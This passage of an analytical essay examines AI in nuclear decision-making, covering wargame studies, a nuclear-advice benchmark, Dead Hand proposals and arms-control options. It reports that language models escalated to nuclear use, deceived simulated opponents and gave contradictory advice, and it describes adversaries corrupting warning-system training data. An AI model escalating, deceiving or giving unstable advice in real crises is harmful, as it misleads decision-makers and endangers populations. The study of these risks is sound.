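| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are based on only 14 plays per model, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is a single case. The column for tactical use seems to include any action that scored 450 or more, so it may overstate actual use. A model that went straight to threatening strategic strikes would be counted there without having used a weapon.

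The rules of the game explain part of the violence. The simulation had a small probability of replacing a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86% of games. According to Payne's main text, they caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although some of his footnotes describe the model as choosing them. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war.

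The models also had to act on every turn, so they could not wait to see whether the other side would reciprocate a concession. Every game ended with a winner, which gave them little reason to compromise. The simulation can show that models reason about an opponent's beliefs, deceive, and behave differently under a deadline, but because no humans played, it cannot show how they would advise a real leader or whether they read signals worse than people do. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. That finding supports Johnson's concern more directly, though the crisis had no nuclear options.

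Payne's claim that high mutual credibility sped up conflict has much weaker support. It rests on only three games, one for each model playing itself, and their results are too mixed to establish a general effect. Two Claudes that found each other highly credible reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. But two equally credible GPT-5.2s didn't reach nuclear use until turn 6 and played for 40 turns, while two Geminis that distrusted each other reached it on turn 1.

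### How stable the advice is

A newer test is closer to how a decision-support system might work. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis, and the model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how urgent the situation sounded. They gave each model every prompt five times, shuffling the answer options, and collected about 380,000 responses across all the scenarios.

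The share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, which it did in 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use.

These rates look very different from Payne's, even for GPT-5.2, which both studies tested. Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Payne counts whether a model crossed a threshold at any point in a game, and his games averaged about 16 turns. A model with an independent 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use a nuclear weapon in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is still well below GPT-5.2's 64%, so the deadlines, the accidents and the pressure to win probably account for much of the rest.

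Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often contradicted themselves. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same system the same question could therefore get opposite advice on whether to choose a nuclear option. Repeating the question would reveal the inconsistency, but consistent advice is not necessarily restrained. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often.

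On average, the models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of responses) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference may not be bias, since the countries' nuclear doctrines differ. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

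The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show that the models are more dangerous advisers than people. It also leaves out much of what a real adviser might suggest, such as private signaling, consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the crisis prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time. The instability of the models' answers is harder to dismiss, because a leader in a hurry may ask only once and not see that the answer can change.

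### Johnson's later work and what has changed

In *The AI Commander Problem* (2022), published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Johnson argues that AI will become a strategic actor in its own right as people and machines grow more closely integrated, whatever the formal chain of command. He rejects the hope that efficient, rational machines can make up for human weaknesses in war while people keep meaningful control. In the 2020 article he feared that support tools would replace a commander's judgment, and here he suggests that they could in effect take over the commander's role. The evidence so far does not establish this stronger claim. In the Chinese ship case, one analyst's mistake spread through an organization that was still able to reverse it.

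Some assumptions in the 2020 article have not held up well. Johnson thought strategic decisions would remain fundamentally human for the foreseeable future, partly because algorithms could not capture how people think about one another's minds. Payne's models had no human feelings, but they did reason about their opponents' beliefs. They were often accurate, though they could still misjudge an opponent badly.

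Johnson also expected military planners to overcome their distrust of machines once AI had matched or beaten people in complex wargames. The analyst in the Chinese ship case relied on a chatbot for a much more ordinary task, identifying a ship's cargo, and the chatbot got it wrong.

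## Which nuclear tasks should AI be given?

The best-known case for letting AI launch American nuclear weapons appeared eight months before Johnson's article. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. A hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might arrive in six minutes, about a fifth of the time a long-range missile takes. Stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before the United States had reacted.

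Under their proposal, the President would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. Perimeter's sensors look for nuclear explosions on home soil, but this system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux* that the system would not necessarily wait for a detonation.

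Lowther and McGiffin present this as one of four options. The United States could instead build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, or place fast weapons near its rivals' borders to push them toward arms control. Lowther and McGiffin write that their main concern is shrinking decision time, whichever option the country picks. They also concede that AI might relieve the pressure only "to a small degree".

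### Replies to the American "Dead Hand"

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that they had exaggerated the threat. Russia's Avangard, a warhead that glides to its target on an unpredictable path, is slower over long distances than an ordinary long-range missile, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can reach ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines off the coast have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington since the Cold War. These points are persuasive, but O'Brien does not discuss the hypersonic cruise missile on which the six-minute figure is based.

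Johnson's argument about data would hold even if warning time had shrunk. Before a war, an adversary would try to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the sensors and the communication links. A Go player can always see where the stones are, so the Go program that Lowther and McGiffin mention did not have to deal with missing or false data. Launch software designed to be cautious about missing or contradictory data might fail to fire when the President wanted it to, while software designed to tolerate gaps might fire by mistake.

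Even very rare false alarms would be a serious problem. In the earlier example with invented numbers, two independent sensors together gave one false alarm in a million days. A system that launched on every such alarm would have about a 1.8% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake over 50 years. If one program interpreted both feeds and gave false alarms as often as a single sensor, the system would launch by mistake about once every three years.

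Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who co-wrote the survey experiments on automated threats, told Field that he did not expect the United States to build such a system. The country is confident that it can retaliate after absorbing an attack, so a few minutes of warning matter less. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting many American deaths in the enemy's first strike. But an automated launch would not stop warheads already in flight. It would mainly serve to discourage an attack, which submarines at sea already do without the risk that faulty software starts a war.

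O'Brien lists affordable remedies for the risk that the President might die or lose contact with the forces. These remedies include mobile command posts, backup communications, mid-air refueling for the President's aircraft and sealed orders for submarine commanders.

### Warning, communications and cyber defense

Using AI for nuclear tasks other than launch has much wider support, and Johnson grants that it could bring real gains. Machine learning could help protect networks against jamming, hacking and physical attack. It could also improve warning systems and take over tiring, repetitive work. Drones could relay messages when satellites fail, replacing signal rockets like Perimeter's.

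Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, make a similar case, noting that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. They mostly mean rule-based software, which follows if/then instructions written by experts. It is often reliable in predictable conditions but poor in novel ones, so it is better suited to passing on an order than to judging an unfamiliar threat. They considered machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, partly because doctored inputs can make a neural network produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

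Recognizing a missile launch is nonetheless better suited to machine learning than Johnson's discussion implies. Militaries have data on earlier missile launches, though nobody has data on real nuclear attacks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that indicate a failing sensor. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Such a tool might have identified the reflected sunlight behind the false alarm Petrov faced. It would be much less help in judging whether a real launch was a test or the start of a war, because that depends on the political situation.

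Software could also connect evidence that people have overlooked. O'Brien recalls the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that American intelligence photographed at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and again as it unloaded in Cuba just before the 1962 missile crisis. Analysts did not put the evidence together until January 1963. In the meantime, American commanders planned to bomb and invade the island. The chatbot in the Chinese ship case was used for much the same task and made a false connection, so such tools are useful only if somebody has time to check the connections they suggest.

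Faster software might provide some of that time. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that quicker detection could let leaders think more slowly and deliberately. But Johnson puts NORAD's assessment at under three minutes, so even instant software would give the President less than three extra minutes. That would be valuable to a President who has less than ten, if military planners did not use it up by demanding a faster launch.

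Johnson worries most that the same systems open new routes for attack. An adversary could corrupt a warning system's training data or find inputs that it misreads, and the operators might not notice. The result could be a false alarm or a missed attack. Discovering an intrusion could also be dangerous. A state that finds spyware in its warning network may fear that the code can also switch the network off, and conclude that a strike is coming. Hackers can attack ordinary software too, but machine learning adds training data to what a state has to protect.

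Johnson also argues that people cannot supervise machines that work too fast for them to follow. This is a strong objection to software that acts by itself, but a weaker one to software that only reports. Even if a warning tool produces its answer in a second, an officer can then check the radar.

Cyber defense is a harder case, because a program may have to stop an intrusion before anyone can approve its response. If the program mistook a genuine launch order for an intrusion, it could block the order. Designers could let it isolate infected computers but not the links that carry presidential orders, though those links would then have less protection.

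Horowitz expects that, with experience, people will trust these tools too much at first, then too little, and eventually match their trust more closely to the tools' performance. Too little trust is also dangerous, since officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. His model is plausible for tools that people use every day, but nuclear alarms are rare, so officers would get little of the experience that is supposed to correct their trust.

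### Who is likely to automate

Johnson predicts that automation will most attract authoritarian states that are unsure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A ruler who fears a coup may want only a small circle of trusted officials to handle nuclear weapons. Rulers may also want retaliation that does not depend on vulnerable commanders if they fear a disarming strike. Johnson names China, North Korea and Pakistan as authoritarian states that might automate. He expects democracies to be more reluctant because of public opinion, accountable leaders, mature relations between civilians and the military, and values shared with allies.

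The fear of a coup supports a narrower kind of automation than Johnson suggests. A ruler who distrusts his missile crews has a reason to automate the steps that carry out his orders, so that fewer people can disobey them, but no obvious reason to let a machine give the order. China, as Johnson describes it, stores warheads apart from missiles and shows no sign of having delegated launch authority to officers. Johnson thinks this desire for control could lead China to automate, but it could just as easily make its leaders avoid automation.

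Perimeter fits the prediction, since an authoritarian government built it out of fear that a first strike would kill its leaders. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as Poseidon and a possible bomber, also fits. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its new B-21 bomber. Horowitz quotes the general then in charge of the bomber force as saying, "I like the man in the loop".

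Other American evidence fits less well. During the Cold War, the United States gave officers aboard aircraft some control over nuclear weapons in advance, so a democracy was also willing to delegate, though to people rather than machines. Lowther and McGiffin proposed going further because they feared the country would be unable to retaliate in time, a fear Johnson associates with insecure authoritarian states. Their proposal was not government policy, but it shows that this fear can make automation attractive in a democracy too.

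Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the effect of the political system is hard to separate from that of a weak second strike. The United States is democratic and confident in its forces, while North Korea is neither. Britain is more informative because it is a democracy with a small submarine-based force. It prepares for the loss of its government with a handwritten letter from the prime minister to each submarine commander. Russia is authoritarian and has a large, varied arsenal, yet it keeps Perimeter in service.

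Both cases suggest that the political system matters, but two cases are too few to settle the question. Horowitz gives more weight to a state's confidence in its second strike, and suggests that Russia is interested in uncrewed weapons because it feels weaker than the United States in conventional forces. Johnson had found no clear evidence that China was using AI in its NC3 or planning to, so he was forecasting what China would do.

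### What governments have promised and done

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. According to Horowitz, the United States, Britain, France and China have all said that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. He cites a joint paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in July 2022, and the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi.

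The American promise is weaker than Johnson's summary suggests. It covers the information that reaches the President as well as the launch order, but requires only that a human take part. An AI system could still write a threat assessment for an officer to approve. The US-China agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls the agreement a nonbinding consensus and warns that AI elsewhere in the command system may give leaders false confidence in their information.

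Russia is missing from Horowitz's list. In most accounts of Perimeter, officers in a bunker control the launch, but a Russian commitment would still be valuable because Viktor Khalin, a retired general, has claimed that the system also has an automatic mode. A promise of human control would cover Perimeter, but a promise about AI might not, because the system can run on fixed rules.

Broader agreements do little to fill these gaps. Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. But the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that none of the main initiatives on military AI adequately addresses new paths to nuclear escalation, including those that decision-support systems create.

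Nuclear uses of AI do not seem to be the Pentagon's priority. Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) reported in June that these uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects were continuing, such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity.

Strategic Command has sounded more enthusiastic. In March 2026 its commander described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The two accounts are compatible because the commander was talking about analyzing large streams of data, which is a form of decision support, the use that worries Johnson most.

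Nuclear and conventional software are also becoming harder to separate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces, with AI interpreting the incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Software adopted for conventional war could therefore influence nuclear decisions, even if nobody has tested it for that purpose.

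### What human control would require

A President who approves a launch has little real control if the only account of events comes from a machine and there is no time to question it. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* similarly argued that having a human in the loop is not enough.

Leaders need time above all, and better software is only one way to get it. A President willing to wait for confirmed explosions has far longer than ten minutes to decide. In its *Cyber Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022), the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged nuclear states to revise their policies and give the chain of command more time to review intelligence in a crisis. Leaders also need evidence that has not passed through the same software, such as radar data that an officer can examine directly.

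Officers must be free to reject a machine's advice, and they need practice in doing so. Asking them whether they would reject it is a poor test. Field describes a study in which pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it with no other evidence, then told the researchers there had been some. A better test would put false warnings into nuclear exercises and count how many crews accepted them.

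Militaries would have to test the software as well as the crews, and test it again whenever it changed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent and comprehensive checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. While the United States was conducting one in 2022, the organization called for the review to include congressional oversight and experts from outside the government.

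It now argues that AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that technicians can adequately test a system and that it will then behave as designed. Reviewers could still find practical faults, such as two warning channels that depend on the same program, but they would have much more trouble predicting how a learning system would behave in a nuclear attack.

### Johnson's proposals and the problem of verification

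In 2020, Johnson mainly proposed agreements between states. He suggested that the great powers might ban the use of AI to authorize nuclear launches and ban malicious software aimed at each other's nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems. He wanted the United States and China to resume their suspended talks on strategic stability, possibly with Russia. He also called for circuit breakers, which would halt an automated process before it escalated a conflict.

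The 2024 US-China agreement comes close to his first ban, but it is only a political statement by two countries. A ban on malicious software would address a danger that remains even with a human in the loop, because a President who sees forged data may order a launch in good faith.

Circuit breakers suit some tasks better than others. Staff can switch off an analysis tool if they can do the work by hand, but switching off a communications program during an attack could stop a lawful order from getting through. Johnson doubts that technical controls would necessarily reduce the risk, because political and strategic factors drive decisions to escalate.

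Johnson also doubts that anyone could verify either ban. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government could replace a program as soon as they left. Letting them read the code would show a rival how to attack it. Even a fully cooperative state would struggle to prove how its software would behave, because engineers lack reliable methods for verifying systems that keep learning. Inspectors might confirm that a launch requires a person to press a key, but not that the person would think before pressing it. Malicious software is no easier to police, because it can be hard to distinguish a program that spies on a network from one that could disable it.

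Horowitz suggests a more modest step, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement. The agreement would give governments a forum for sharing information about the systems they deploy, which could help stop an accident from escalating. Governments could benefit without inspecting each other's code.

In a footnote, Johnson lists other measures that would do more to slow a crisis, including taking missiles off high alert and storing warheads apart from their missiles. Inspectors could check stored warheads more easily than software, and leaders would gain time whatever software they used. But a state that feared a first strike would be reluctant to agree, because it would need longer to retaliate and its stored warheads might be easier to destroy.
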